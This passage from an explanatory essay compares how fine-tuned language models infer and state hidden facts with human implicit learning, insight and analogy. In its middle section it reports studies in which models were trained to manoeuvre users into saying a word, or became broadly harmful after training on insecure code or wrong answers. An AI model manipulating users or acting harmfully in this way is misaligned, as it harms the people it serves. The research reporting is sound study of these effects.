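| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How often the coin lands heads | Better than chance on which side a coin favours, but unable to tell biased coins from fair ones |
| Functions | One input and output of a named function, such as 19 and 6 | The rule (here, divide by 3 and round down) | Correct definitions for most of the simple functions |
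| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions are in use | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether four to six named variables add up to an odd or even number | Whether each variable is 0 or 1 | 80% probability on the right value, where guessing gives 50% |

The coin task shows how many examples a model can draw on. Some models trained on a coin that landed heads 70% of the time, and others on one that did so 80% of the time. After *n* flips, the observed share of heads typically differs from the true one by about 0.43/√*n*. To land on the right side of 75% nine times out of ten, someone would need roughly

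*n* ≈ (1.28 × 0.43 / 0.05)² ≈ 121 flips.

The researchers' exact calculation gives 122. When they asked the models directly, all of them preferred 80%, whichever coin they had trained on. But the models trained on the 80% coin preferred that answer more strongly, and the gap was large enough to identify the training coin correctly for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. So the models had picked up the difference between the coins, although their answers alone would not have revealed it.

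In the function task, similar rules gave very different results. GPT-3.5 defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but almost never defined *x* + 5, often answering *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead. Models did well with functions such as *x* + 883, so unusual numbers were not the obstacle. The ability to follow a rule was also largely separate from the ability to state it. In a discussion of the paper, Treutlein and colleagues reported a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well a model computed a function outside the range of its training examples and how well it defined that function.

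The researchers also tested whether models could combine two hidden functions. This was so hard that they first let the models practise with eight of the 19 functions, then tested them on others. The models beat the baseline by 20 percentage points when adding or subtracting two outputs, but by only 6 points when the output of one function was the input to the other. The second task is the closest these experiments come to chaining two newly learned facts, and the models did almost as badly on it as they did with Russ and Hay. The gap between the two scores also fits the earlier finding that models do better when neither lookup depends on the other, although the tasks may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

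The mixture task removed the names to test whether models need a name to attach the hidden fact to. Models had to identify both functions in use from a list of five, which allows ten possible pairs. They beat the baseline, so a name is not essential. But the test prompts copied the layout of the training examples, with the outputs blanked out, and the models may have attached what they learned to that layout instead.

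The parity task looks the hardest, because the sum of several unknown variables does not usually reveal any one of them. But the same variable could appear more than once in a sum, and two copies always add up to an even number, so if *A* + *A* + *B* + *B* + *C* is odd, *C* must be 1. With eight variables drawn at random, about 18% of the five-variable sums reduce to a single variable in this way, or 6% of all examples if the three lengths were equally common. A model may have learned much of the answer from these examples, without solving many equations together.

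GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers tested both models, which did not include the function task. In three of the four, GPT-4 was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage there did not come just from learning the examples more accurately. But the two models may differ in many ways besides size. In the parity task, the researchers also tested two sizes of Llama 3, and the smaller one was better at stating the hidden values.

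### The same examples in the prompt

*Connecting the Dots* reports that GPT-3.5 did worse on every task when it read up to 200 of the examples in the prompt than when it had trained on them. With the examples in the prompt, it did no better than the baseline on the city, coin and parity tasks. GPT-4o did better with the city examples in its prompt, but not as well as the fine-tuned models. The opposite happened with Russ and Hay, where models that failed when the facts were in their weights did much better when the facts were in the prompt.

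Fine-tuning had the advantage of far more examples, up to 32,000 in the parity task. But increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 200 hardly helped, so the number of examples alone may not explain the difference. The models also could not write out any reasoning, which would presumably have helped a great deal when the examples were in the prompt.

The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned models had probably linked the code to Paris during training, rather than recalling their training examples and working out the city when asked. A model that cannot identify Paris from 200 distances in its prompt is unlikely to do so from distances it has to retrieve first. Evans describes the model as learning to compress its data, since one fact about City 50337 can replace thousands of separate distances.

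### Why this can work when chaining fails

Compression may partly explain the difference. If a model comes to treat "City 50337" much like "Paris", it gets better at predicting the distances to Sydney, Santiago and hundreds of other cities, so thousands of examples change its weights in the same direction. A link between Russ and Showing does not help a model predict whom Russ married or where Hay was born. This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers did not measure how many examples a model needs, or whether success grows steadily with their number.

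The other likely reason is that the model already has the hidden concept. A commenter on the researchers' post argued that GPT-3.5 could represent, describe and calculate with a function like *x* − 176 before fine-tuning, so training only had to connect a new name to that representation. Treutlein and colleagues accepted this as a possible explanation but pointed out that models learn to predict new training examples much more reliably than they learn to state the hidden fact. A model can evidently make the connection well enough to predict distances and still be unable to name the city.

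In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea on Gemma 3 12B, an open model. They fine-tuned a single layer on the city and function tasks, and on a task that taught the model to prefer risky or safe options. At nearly every word, the fine-tuning added numbers to that layer's output in almost the same proportions, even in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Fine-tuning did little more than add one fixed list of numbers, which researchers call a steering vector.

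They next froze the model's weights and trained only a steering vector. For cities and functions, they added the vector only where the code name appeared. This worked at least as well as fine-tuning. A single vector at the words "City 50337" has little room for facts about French food or instructions for writing Python, so the rest of the model must supply most of that knowledge. Models in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* also did better than chance on unstated relations when training changed only the numbers that represented the new names.

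However, the vector that training found was quite unlike the difference between the code name and the real one, although adding that difference in an early layer also worked. Training again from a different random start gave yet another vector. Wang and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that training steers the model towards concepts it already has. Their results also depended heavily on the method, since fine-tuning all the layers, which is closer to ordinary practice, produced almost no correct answers about the hidden cities and functions.

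The layer where the vector acts may also matter. The best layer was the 2nd for one function and the 15th for Tokyo, which left many later layers for looking up facts about the hidden concept. The model could then treat the code much as it treats the word "Tokyo" and avoid the trouble it has with an invented spouse, whose name it has to find before looking up a birthplace.

An experiment could separate the two reasons, the number of examples and familiarity, by training a model on thousands of distances to an invented city in the middle of the Pacific and on other documents that state a few facts about the city by name. The model would have plenty of evidence about the location but no concept from pretraining to connect it with. If it could still name the city and answer questions about it, the number of examples would matter more than familiarity.

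### Recognising a chatbot from its behaviour

In these tasks, the model infers a general fact from many examples. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether models could instead use facts from training to find the best explanation for something they observe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training text described these habits but included no examples of them.

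The researchers then gave each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies appeared to follow one of these habits, and asked for its name. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, but it also did so 49% of the time when the conversation contained no earlier replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels even made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

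In a second experiment, neither the descriptions nor the examples were in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o over seven rounds on answers with a rising share of words that began with vowels. A copy that had first learned about the three chatbots reached a 50% share after four rounds, whereas an ordinary copy needed all seven. The model that had learned about Axolotl at first also identified itself as Axolotl more often, but it did so less and less after the second round, and by the sixth it did so less often than before the vowel training.

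Imran and colleagues take the faster learning as support for abduction, though they acknowledge that the later decline might be evidence against it or just ordinary forgetting. A simpler possible explanation is that reading many descriptions of answers full of vowels made such answers easier to learn, whether or not the model inferred which chatbot it was supposed to be. The experiment cannot rule this out because the ordinary copy had no comparable training. A better control would be a copy trained on the same habits without the chatbots' names.

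### Models that describe their own training

The hidden fact can also be about the model's own behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to choose risky lotteries without labelling the choices as risky. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that these models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Others that had learned to write insecure code could say that their code was insecure. Models can also infer what kind of author a text implies. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that models that had learned to give nineteenth-century bird names began to act in general as if they were living in that century.

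*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results in open models. After fine-tuning, models described themselves accurately in all their answers about risk and in 82% to 85% of their answers about insecure code. In a third task, models learned to manoeuvre the user into saying a particular word, and 56% to 72% of their answers correctly reflected this aim. A single steering vector again produced most of the effect.

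This raises the question of whether the models know anything about themselves. A vector that makes the idea of risk more prominent could lead a model both to choose risky lotteries and to answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without examining its own choices. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to be cautious, the words that best matched the vector included "cautious" and "lowering". The vectors that Bozoukov and colleagues found for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, so the models did not seem to use one general ability to observe themselves.

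Other results are harder to explain in this way. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using randomly chosen weights for several of their features. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that the models could then state those weights accurately without seeing any of their choices. One prominent idea would not be enough, because the model has to keep several quantities apart. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Binder and colleagues, who found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the others had trained on records of that behaviour.

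No one seems to have published a repeat of the city task on a 2026 frontier model. The newest related results are in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, either of which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then retrained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they scored the most harmful of ten replies to each of 320 provocative prompts, and asked the models to rate themselves. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the three sizes.

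| Latest training | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Before this training, the models rated themselves close to 0. Across all the versions, self-ratings and harmfulness had a correlation of 0.79. But a model that has learned to give wrong answers may call itself harmful as just another wrong answer. Self-ratings rose less in the models trained on insecure code, which are better evidence because they were not trained to answer questions incorrectly.

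The models' self-ratings were also least informative after retraining. At that point, the trivia models rated themselves as less harmful than the code models rated themselves, although the trivia models' worst replies were considerably more harmful.

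## People who pick up a hidden rule without being told it

People can also pick up a rule from examples that never state it, and they often seem unable to say what they have learned. The classic test is artificial grammar learning, which the psychologist Arthur Reber introduced in 1967. Participants memorise strings of letters, such as VTVTM and XMMXRVM, that look random but follow hidden rules. The experimenter tells them only afterwards that there are rules, without saying what they are, and asks them to sort new strings by whether they follow the rules.

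The rules form a finite-state grammar, which restricts the letters that can follow one another. It works like a map of one-way streets, each marked with a letter, where every route from the entrance to the exit spells a permitted string. People typically sort 60% to 70% of new strings correctly, when guessing would give 50%. If they guess whenever they don't know, a score of 65% means that they knew the answer for about 30% of the strings. Yet they can put almost none of what they know into words, according to the description of the standard result in *Manipulating attentional load in sequence learning through random number generation*.

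### Rules, fragments or whole strings

Reber argued that people learn abstract rules without being aware of them. Others think people remember fragments, such as common pairs and triplets of letters, or compare each new string with the ones they memorised. Either method would let someone sort many strings correctly without knowing the grammar.

Suppose someone has memorised XMXRTTVTM, VTTVTRM, XMMXRVM and VTVTM, which *Unconscious knowledge* gives as examples from one grammar. The grammar also permits XXRVTM, in which four of the five pairs of neighbouring letters are familiar from the memorised strings. If we change the V to an X, only two pairs are familiar. Someone who counts familiar pairs would therefore prefer the permitted string to the altered one.

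According to *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries*, finite-state grammars can hardly settle this dispute because the permitted fragments capture most of their structure. Mirror symmetry is a better test because a learner has to keep track of the first half of a sequence and compare it in reverse order with the second, so knowing familiar fragments is not enough. *Fluency Expresses Implicit Knowledge of Tonal Symmetry* makes a similar distinction between learning fragments and learning symmetries as such.

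### Asking people what they know

Shanks and St. John (1994) objected that questionnaires can miss what people know, as they may have done in some studies of transitive inference. They argued that a test of awareness must target the knowledge people used and be sensitive enough to detect all of it. For example, someone who accepts strings because TM is a familiar ending may have nothing to say when asked about "the rules".

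Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) had already used a more direct method, asking people to mark the letters that made each string seem right or wrong. The marked letters could account for how well people sorted the strings, which suggests that people were consciously using simple, imperfect rules. But someone who accepts a string on a vague feeling may pick out letters afterwards only because the experimenter asked for a reason.

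One reply to the objection is to look at answers that people call guesses. *Unconscious knowledge* describes an experiment in which people were right 65% of the time when they said they were guessing, and their accuracy did not reliably rise with their confidence. However, the 65% figure comes from only ten people, whose scores varied widely, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 79%. People may also say "guess" when they mean they are not very sure.

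Knowlton, Ramus and Squire (1992) found that patients with amnesia sorted new strings about as well as healthy people did, but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. This makes it less likely that people sort by consciously remembering particular strings. Both tasks could still use the same memory, weakened in the patients, since a general sense of familiarity may be enough for sorting but not for recognition.

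A person can also know that a string is right without knowing why. Most English speakers are sure that "a big red ball" sounds better than "a red big ball", but few could state the rule about the order of adjectives. So someone who is confident in an answer is aware of knowing something, but may not be aware of the rule behind it. People in these experiments can probably use more knowledge than they can explain, though much of that knowledge may be simpler than the grammar.

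### Artificial languages given to GPT-4o and o3-mini

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, gave three artificial-language experiments to GPT-4o and o3-mini and compared the results with published human data. The models learned from examples in the prompt, not by fine-tuning, so they could consult the examples during the test, whereas people had to remember them. The study therefore cannot show whether models can state rules they learned in training. Because o3-mini is a reasoning model, only GPT-4o's short answers strictly count as answers given without reasoning aloud.

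In one experiment, based on work by Schuler and colleagues (2016), people learned nine invented nouns. Some formed their plural with "-ka", and each of the others had its own ending. The participants then had to give the plurals of six new nouns.

| | "-ka" on five of nine nouns | "-ka" on three of nine nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Plurals with "-ka" in the examples | 76% | 59% |
| Adults' use of "-ka" | 65% | 52% |
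| Children's use of "-ka" | 92% | 17% |
| o3-mini's use of "-ka" | 76% | 57% |
| GPT-4o's use of "-ka" | 42% | 5% |

Adults and o3-mini used "-ka" about as often as they had encountered it. Children used it for nearly all new nouns if most of the nouns they had learned were regular, and rarely otherwise. GPT-4o was also sensitive to the number of regular nouns, but it used "-ka" much less than the children did.

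Ma and Xu then asked the models how they had chosen and what patterns they had noticed. o3-mini identified "-ka" as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs with five regular nouns, and in 7 of 15 with three. GPT-4o never did, yet with five regular nouns it had used "-ka" about twice as often as it would have by choosing at random among the five endings. In some runs, it named both "-ka" and "-po" as regular, which counted as a failure but suggests partial knowledge. The 15 runs used only three orders of the examples, and GPT-4o's settings made its answers vary as little as possible, so the runs are much weaker evidence than 15 different people would be.

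Another experiment, first run by Valian and Coulson (1988), used sentences made of two phrases. Each phrase had a marker word followed by a content word, and each marker went with only one group of content words. "Alt deech erd hift" was correct, but "alt hift erd deech" paired the markers with the wrong content words. People almost never accepted sentences with words in the wrong order, but they took longer to learn the pairings. When the same two markers appeared in every sentence, people's errors fell from 6.5 in the first 24 test sentences to 2.1 in the last 24, although nobody told them which answers were right.

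GPT-4o accepted none of the incorrect sentences and about 60% of the correct ones, and it did not improve during the test. When asked to explain, it could describe the two kinds of word but not the pairings. If it had used only what it described, it would have accepted some sentences with wrong pairings, so it was evidently using something it did not report, perhaps a comparison with the examples in the prompt. o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence, and in many runs it explained that a sentence had to match one of the examples. That explanation was consistent with its answers, although the strategy was poor.

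The last experiment used two finite-state grammars from *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* (2020). In that study, 15 people learned each grammar by judging strings and being told after each one whether they were right. Both people and models improved with practice and did better on the simpler grammar. They then answered seven questions, such as which letters were likely to follow X, and again did better on the simpler grammar.

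These questions ask directly about the fragments that people had probably used, which is close to what Shanks and St. John wanted from a test of awareness, although Ma and Xu treat them as a test of implicit knowledge. The scores of people and models are also hard to compare, because people had seen 480 strings and chose from several options, while the models had seen 120 and received no options.

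### A shortcut in a number puzzle

In artificial grammar learning, it is hard to tell exactly what people have learned, but the number reduction task has a single hidden rule, and people who discover it can finish much faster. Participants see a row of eight digits, each 1, 4 or 9, and compare the first two. If the two are the same, the answer is that digit, and if they differ, it is the remaining one of the three. They then compare this answer with the next digit in the row, and so on until they have seven answers, the last of which is the solution. For the row 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4, the answers are 1 9 1 4 4 1 9, so the solution is 9.

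The experimenters choose the rows so that the last three answers always mirror the three before them. In the example, 9 1 4 is followed by 4 1 9. The second answer is therefore always the solution, and anyone who notices this can stop there. People know they may submit the solution as soon as they have it, but nobody tells them about the mirror pattern. Because the digits change from row to row, they can't find the shortcut by repeating the same key presses.

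Wagner and colleagues (2004) used the task to test whether sleep helps people discover the rule. As Verleger, Rose and colleagues (2013) recount in *Insights into sleep's role for insight*, people worked through 90 rows, took an eight-hour break and then did up to 300 more. Of the 22 who slept during the break, 13 discovered the rule, compared with 10 of the 44 who stayed awake. After discovering it, people needed about 2.4 seconds per row instead of 8.7.

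Two more groups of 20 did the whole task without a break, one in the evening and the other in the morning after a night's sleep. Five people in each group discovered the rule. Being well rested was therefore not enough, and sleep seemed to help only people who had already practised. This kind of sudden discovery is a form of insight, although most research on insight uses problems that people know they have to solve.

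### Light sleep, deep sleep or neither

Later experiments have given conflicting results on whether sleep helps, and which kind of sleep does. Verleger and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, had people sleep for only three hours between the two sessions, in either the first or the second half of the night. In *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021) had people rest for 20 minutes in a dark room while holding a plastic bottle that would fall and wake them if they nodded off. The researchers then grouped people by whether they had stayed awake, entered only the lightest stage of sleep (N1), or reached the next stage (N2).

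Vickrey and Lerner (2023), in *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection*, again studied a full night of sleep. They randomly assigned people to a day awake, a quiet night or a night with pink noise, a steady sound that is strongest at low frequencies. Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments*, tested the claim about light sleep with the same kind of nap but a different task. People learned which button to press for a cloud of moving dots. At first only the direction of movement indicated the correct button, but later the colour of the dots did too, and nobody told the participants about the change.

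| Experiment | People who slept and found the rule | People who stayed awake and found it |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues | 13 of 22 (59%) | 10 of 44 (23%) |
| Verleger and colleagues | First half of the night: 9 of 29 (31%)<br>Second half: 5 of 26 (19%) | Not tested |
| Lacaux and colleagues | N1 only: 20 of 24 (83%)<br>N2: 2 of 14 (14%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Vickrey and Lerner | Quiet night: 4 of 22 (18%)<br>Pink noise: 1 of 25 (4%) | 0 of 25 |
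| Löwe and colleagues | N1 only: 14 of 22 (64%)<br>N2: 24 of 28 (86%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |

The two nap experiments contradict each other about N2. Lacaux and colleagues found that the benefit of light sleep disappeared in people who reached N2, whereas Löwe and colleagues found the highest success rate in that group. Löwe and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that N1 would help, but their data did not support it. The tasks differ, and noticing that colour matters may require something other than noticing a pattern in one's own answers. The groups are also small, so a few people more or less would change the percentages a good deal.

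Neither nap experiment controlled who fell asleep, so people who drift into light sleep may simply be better at finding rules. Lacaux and colleagues have some evidence against this. Sixteen other people found the rule before the rest period, and only three of them then slept lightly without going deeper. *Memory loss at sleep onset* (Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment from the same laboratory that included another hidden rule, about the positions of objects on a grid. Only seven people found that rule after the rest, too few to test the idea.

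The results for a whole night of sleep are less contradictory, but the size of the effect is still uncertain. Vickrey and Lerner reported no significant difference between their three groups, although the people who slept quietly did best. Very few participants discovered the rule, so even a real benefit would have been hard to detect.

### Using a rule and being able to state it

In the original sleep experiment, everyone who began to take the shortcut could describe the rule in a questionnaire. In Vickrey and Lerner's study, by contrast, fifteen participants took the shortcut but only five could describe it, so at least ten used a rule they did not report.

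These ten people probably had some idea what they were doing, since they had to submit their solution early. They may have found that stopping early worked without noticing the mirror pattern, or may not have thought of it as the kind of regularity the questionnaire asked about. Shanks and St. John's objection applies here too. Asking "Why did you stop after the second answer?" might have revealed more.

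People can also state a rule without using it. Four of the people tested by Lacaux and colleagues described the shortcut afterwards but had not taken it, because they thought it would be cheating. An experimenter who looked only at their speed would have concluded that they had not discovered it.

Small changes in speed might be better evidence of knowledge that people can't report. Verleger and colleagues found that, even before sleeping, 26 of their 55 participants gave the last two answers faster than the third and fourth. The rule makes the last two answers predictable, and the researchers interpret the difference in speed as implicit learning. However, the last two answers also repeat keys that people have just pressed, which alone could make them faster. Rows without the mirror pattern would provide a fairer comparison.

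The people who showed this speed-up were hardly more likely to discover the rule later (7 of 26) than those who didn't (7 of 29). We would expect a larger difference if the speed-up were an early stage of discovering the rule. Verleger and colleagues suggest that deep sleep early in the night helps make implicit knowledge explicit, but so few people made this change that the evidence is weak. Lacaux and colleagues found no sign of implicit knowledge in the people who discovered the rule before they suddenly became faster.

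Fine-tuned models also show a gap between using hidden information and stating it. They could follow a hidden function without defining it, or name a hidden city and still misjudge its distance from nearby places. Some reasons for this gap in people, such as thinking that a shortcut is cheating, are unlikely to apply to these models. A more likely reason is that training rewarded the models for predicting outputs and distances, but never for stating the function or city that connected them.

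People also have an advantage when asked for the rule, because they can recall examples, try out a possible rule and change it before they answer. A correct statement may therefore come from reasoning they did only after being asked. The fine-tuned models had to answer at once, so they had no comparable chance to work it out.

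## People solving problems with knowledge they already have: hints and sudden insight

People can know something, be able to explain it, and still fail to use it when it would solve a problem. Gick and Holyoak (1980) showed this in *Analogical Problem Solving* with a problem about a patient with a stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that only the tumour receives the full dose.

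Some participants had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead there, but they are laid with mines that only a large force would set off. The general divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they all reach the fortress at the same time.

The story and the problem have no bridge entity, so this is not a two-hop question. Both facts about apple seeds contained the word "pips", whereas the fortress and the tumour share only a pattern. In each case, a target in the middle needs the full force, but its surroundings can take only a little of it. Psychologists use the term "analogical transfer" for carrying a solution from one such case to another.

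### What a hint supplies

Without the story, 8% of students found the solution. When they had the story in front of them and knew it might help, 76% did.

In a later experiment, Gick and Holyoak had 27 people memorise three stories, including the one about the general, and write down what they remembered of each. They all then tried the tumour problem. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might give a hint, and 11 of the 12 solved it. Only three of the other 15 solved it, and two of those three gave incomplete solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories. Both groups had recalled about three quarters of the general's story, so forgetting does not explain the difference.

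The hint gave people a reason to search their memories and narrowed the search to three stories, but it did not identify the relevant story or explain how an army is like a ray. Gick and Holyoak point out that people could have tried each story in turn, which would be impractical in everyday life, where almost anything a person knows might be relevant. The memory systems that failed to connect a user's cat with a question about lilies had a similar problem.

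People still have to work out how the story applies. In another version, the general divides his army in the same way, but so that the whole country can see a parade. Even with the hint, only 49% of the students who read this version solved the tumour problem. One student who had read the original story suggested repeated weak doses, then doubted that they would work. When the experimenter suggested going back to the story, the student noticed the small groups of soldiers and proposed weak rays from several directions.

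*Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) reports that about 10% of people typically solve the tumour problem without a story, 30% with the story but no hint, and 75% after the hint. If we use 10% as the guessing rate in the formula for lucky guesses, 22% used the story unprompted and 72% could use it with or without the hint. So about seven in ten of the people who could use the story did so only after the hint. This resembles the compositionality gap, but the comparison is loose because the hint also came with another attempt at the problem. More time alone probably wouldn't have helped much. In a control group of ten who read an unrelated story between attempts, nobody who had failed to solve the problem before the break solved it afterwards.

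Most people who used the story without a hint knew they were using it, unlike the people in Maier's experiment with hanging cords, who rarely reported the cue that had helped them.

Even having the right words in memory may not be enough to solve a problem. Weisberg, DiCamillo and Phillips (1978) had people memorise pairs of words, including "candle" and "box", before asking them to fix a candle to a wall. The solution is to use the box that holds the tacks as a shelf. Learning the pair helped only those who knew that one of the pairs was relevant.

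### Comparing two stories

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, tried to make the general's solution easier to transfer by having people summarise the story, or by adding a diagram or a statement of the principle, but none of this helped much. People did better when they were also given a second story, about firefighters who surround a blaze and all throw water on it at once, and described what the two stories had in common. The idea is that comparing the stories gives people a general description of the solution, without details such as soldiers or water.

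*Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) tested whether the comparison itself mattered and whether the benefit lasted. The table shows some of its results alongside those from 1980.

| What people had read | Solved without a hint | Solved in all, after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| The general's story alone | 41% | 76% |
| Two stories, not compared | 16% | 74% |
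| Two stories, compared | 47% | 68% |
| Two stories, compared, then 30 minutes on another task | 11% | 71% |
| Two stories, compared, then a week's delay and a different room | 7% | 47% |

Comparing the stories roughly tripled the number of people who solved the problem unprompted, but made no difference to how many could solve it after a hint. Comparison seems to help people notice that the stories are relevant rather than help them apply the stories. But the groups had only 15 to 35 people, and oddly, people given one story in 1980 did better than people later given two stories without comparing them. Recalling their story from memory may have helped the 1980 participants.

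The benefit of comparing stories disappeared after people spent half an hour on a questionnaire for another experiment. Without a hint, they solved the problem about as often as would be expected of people who had read no story, though most could still solve it after a hint. Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got people to use the stories unprompted after a week and a change of setting, but they had to provide three stories, ask detailed questions about what mattered in them, and reword the tumour problem to emphasise a feature it shared with the stories.

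Comparing examples can also help people recall something they learned long before. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) found that people who compared two examples of a principle were then better at recalling an older case that fitted it. This is more encouraging for everyday problem solving, because nobody had to prepare the older memory in advance.

### When people need no hint

People often use an earlier solution unprompted if the new problem looks like the old one. Holyoak and Koh tested 21 students whose psychology textbook explained the tumour problem and its solution. Three to seven days after the class discussed it, the students read about an expensive lightbulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could repair the filament but would break the glass, and a weak one would do nothing. With no hint, 81% suggested aiming several weak lasers at the filament from different directions,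 compared with one of ten students who had other textbooks. Most of the few in the first group who failed could not solve the tumour problem either, so they had probably never learned its solution.

The researchers suggest that each feature of a new problem activates memories that share it, and that a memory comes to mind when its shared features together activate it enough. A laser, for example, is much more like a ray than an army is. In a second experiment, superficial resemblances and similarities that mattered to the solution both made people more likely to use a story unprompted. Once people knew that the story was relevant, the similarities that mattered to the solution affected their ability to use it more than superficial resemblances did.

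Some psychologists think people seem poor at distant analogies in these laboratory tasks only because experimenters choose the story for them and give them no reason to think deeply about it. Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings in molecular biology laboratories and found that scientists often used analogies, but nearly all were to other work in biology. Blanchette and Dunbar (2000) asked people to invent analogies for use in a debate about cutting government deficits, and most of the analogies came from outside politics and economics.

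But recordings and invented analogies don't show how many useful memories people missed. In the laboratory, the experimenter knows that a participant has read about the fortress and can see when she fails to use it. Trench and Minervino (2015) combined the two approaches by asking people for analogies to situations that resembled scenes from popular films they knew. Superficial similarity still strongly affected whether people thought of the films. The tumour experiments may even overestimate how often people use a story without a hint. When a problem comes straight after a story, people may suspect that the experimenter wants them to connect the two, and Holyoak and Koh raise this as a possible explanation for the unprompted successes.

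### Answers that arrive suddenly

Psychologists who study insight often use word problems in which people have to find one word that goes with three others. For "playing", "credit" and "report", the answer is "card". Nearly any English speaker knows all three phrases, so someone who fails usually knows the word but didn't think of it. The answer works much like a bridge entity, except that people have to find it from three words at once.

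People solving a puzzle sometimes work through possible answers deliberately, and sometimes the answer comes suddenly, with a feeling of "aha". Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, asked people after each problem which had happened. In four experiments with verbal and visual puzzles, sudden answers were more often correct. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* (2021) found the same with over 400 people. On three-word problems, 63% of the sudden answers were right, compared with 38% of those worked out step by step.

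Salvi and colleagues propose that a sudden answer reaches awareness only once unconscious processing has finished. Someone who works deliberately always has a partial result to offer, and may guess when time runs out. In support of this, deliberate work led to relatively more wrong answers and fewer missed deadlines than insight did.

A simpler possibility is that being right at least partly produces the feeling of insight. Once "card" comes to mind, people can easily check that it fits all three words, and this certainty may lead them to say they had an insight. Puzzles whose answers are harder to check would make a useful comparison. In puzzles about moving matchsticks to correct a sum, Wiley, Ohlsson and a colleague found a link between the feeling and accuracy only when people had received a hint, and only for solutions that the hint did not directly point to.

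People can also attach the feeling of insight to something that did not cause it. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) suggest that people use the feeling as a quick substitute for reviewing the evidence. In later work, Laukkonen and colleagues scrambled a word in a factual claim. People who had an "aha" when they unscrambled the word were more inclined to believe the claim, although solving the anagram gave them no evidence that it was true.

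### Whether progress is gradual

An answer may arrive suddenly even if the processing behind it was gradual. Bowers, Regehr and colleagues (1990) showed people two sets of three words, only one of which had a solution, a fourth word that went with all three. For example, "playing", "credit" and "report" all go with "card", while "still", "pages" and "music" have no such word in common. People who could not find the solution still picked the solvable set more often than chance. They had some relevant information before they could say the answer, just as a language model's loss can improve before it gives a single correct answer.

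But this may not mean they were getting closer to "card", since words with a common associate may simply seem to belong together. In another task, the researchers revealed up to 15 clues to a single word, one at a time, and asked for a guess after each. The guesses became more closely related to the answer before people found it. This is better evidence of gradual progress, but each clue also added new information, which people could use consciously. A smooth average can also hide sudden jumps that happen at different points for different people.

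Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) instead asked people every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution. The ratings rose gradually for algebra problems but stayed fairly flat for insight problems until just before the answer. These results are compatible with those of Bowers and colleagues if relevant information can build up without making people feel closer to a solution. In that case, people's reports of their progress would be a poor guide to how much of a problem they have solved.

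### Taking a break

Many scientists have described solving a problem after they had put it aside. Sio and Ormerod (2009) combined 117 studies of such breaks, which psychologists call incubation, and found that they helped by about 0.3 of a standard deviation on average. If half of people solved a problem without a break, an effect of that size would mean that roughly 61% would solve it with one.

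Breaks helped most with tasks that called for many ideas, such as thinking of unusual uses for an object, and less with insight problems. They also helped more when people had spent longer on the problem beforehand. Demanding activities during the break reduced the benefit. For verbal insight problems, an easy activity worked better than rest, so recovering from tiredness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Breaks may also help because people go on working on the problem unconsciously, or because they forget a wrong approach.

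People who haven't solved a problem may also come across something that helps. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people insight problems and later showed them related cues without mentioning the connection. People solved more of the problems after seeing the cues than they usually did after unrelated tasks. Gick and Holyoak found less benefit from a similar arrangement. When people tried the tumour problem before reading the story about the general, 35% solved it after the story and before any hint, hardly different from the 41% who read the story first. Trying a problem without solving it therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will recognise the answer when they read it.

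### A connection that nobody had published

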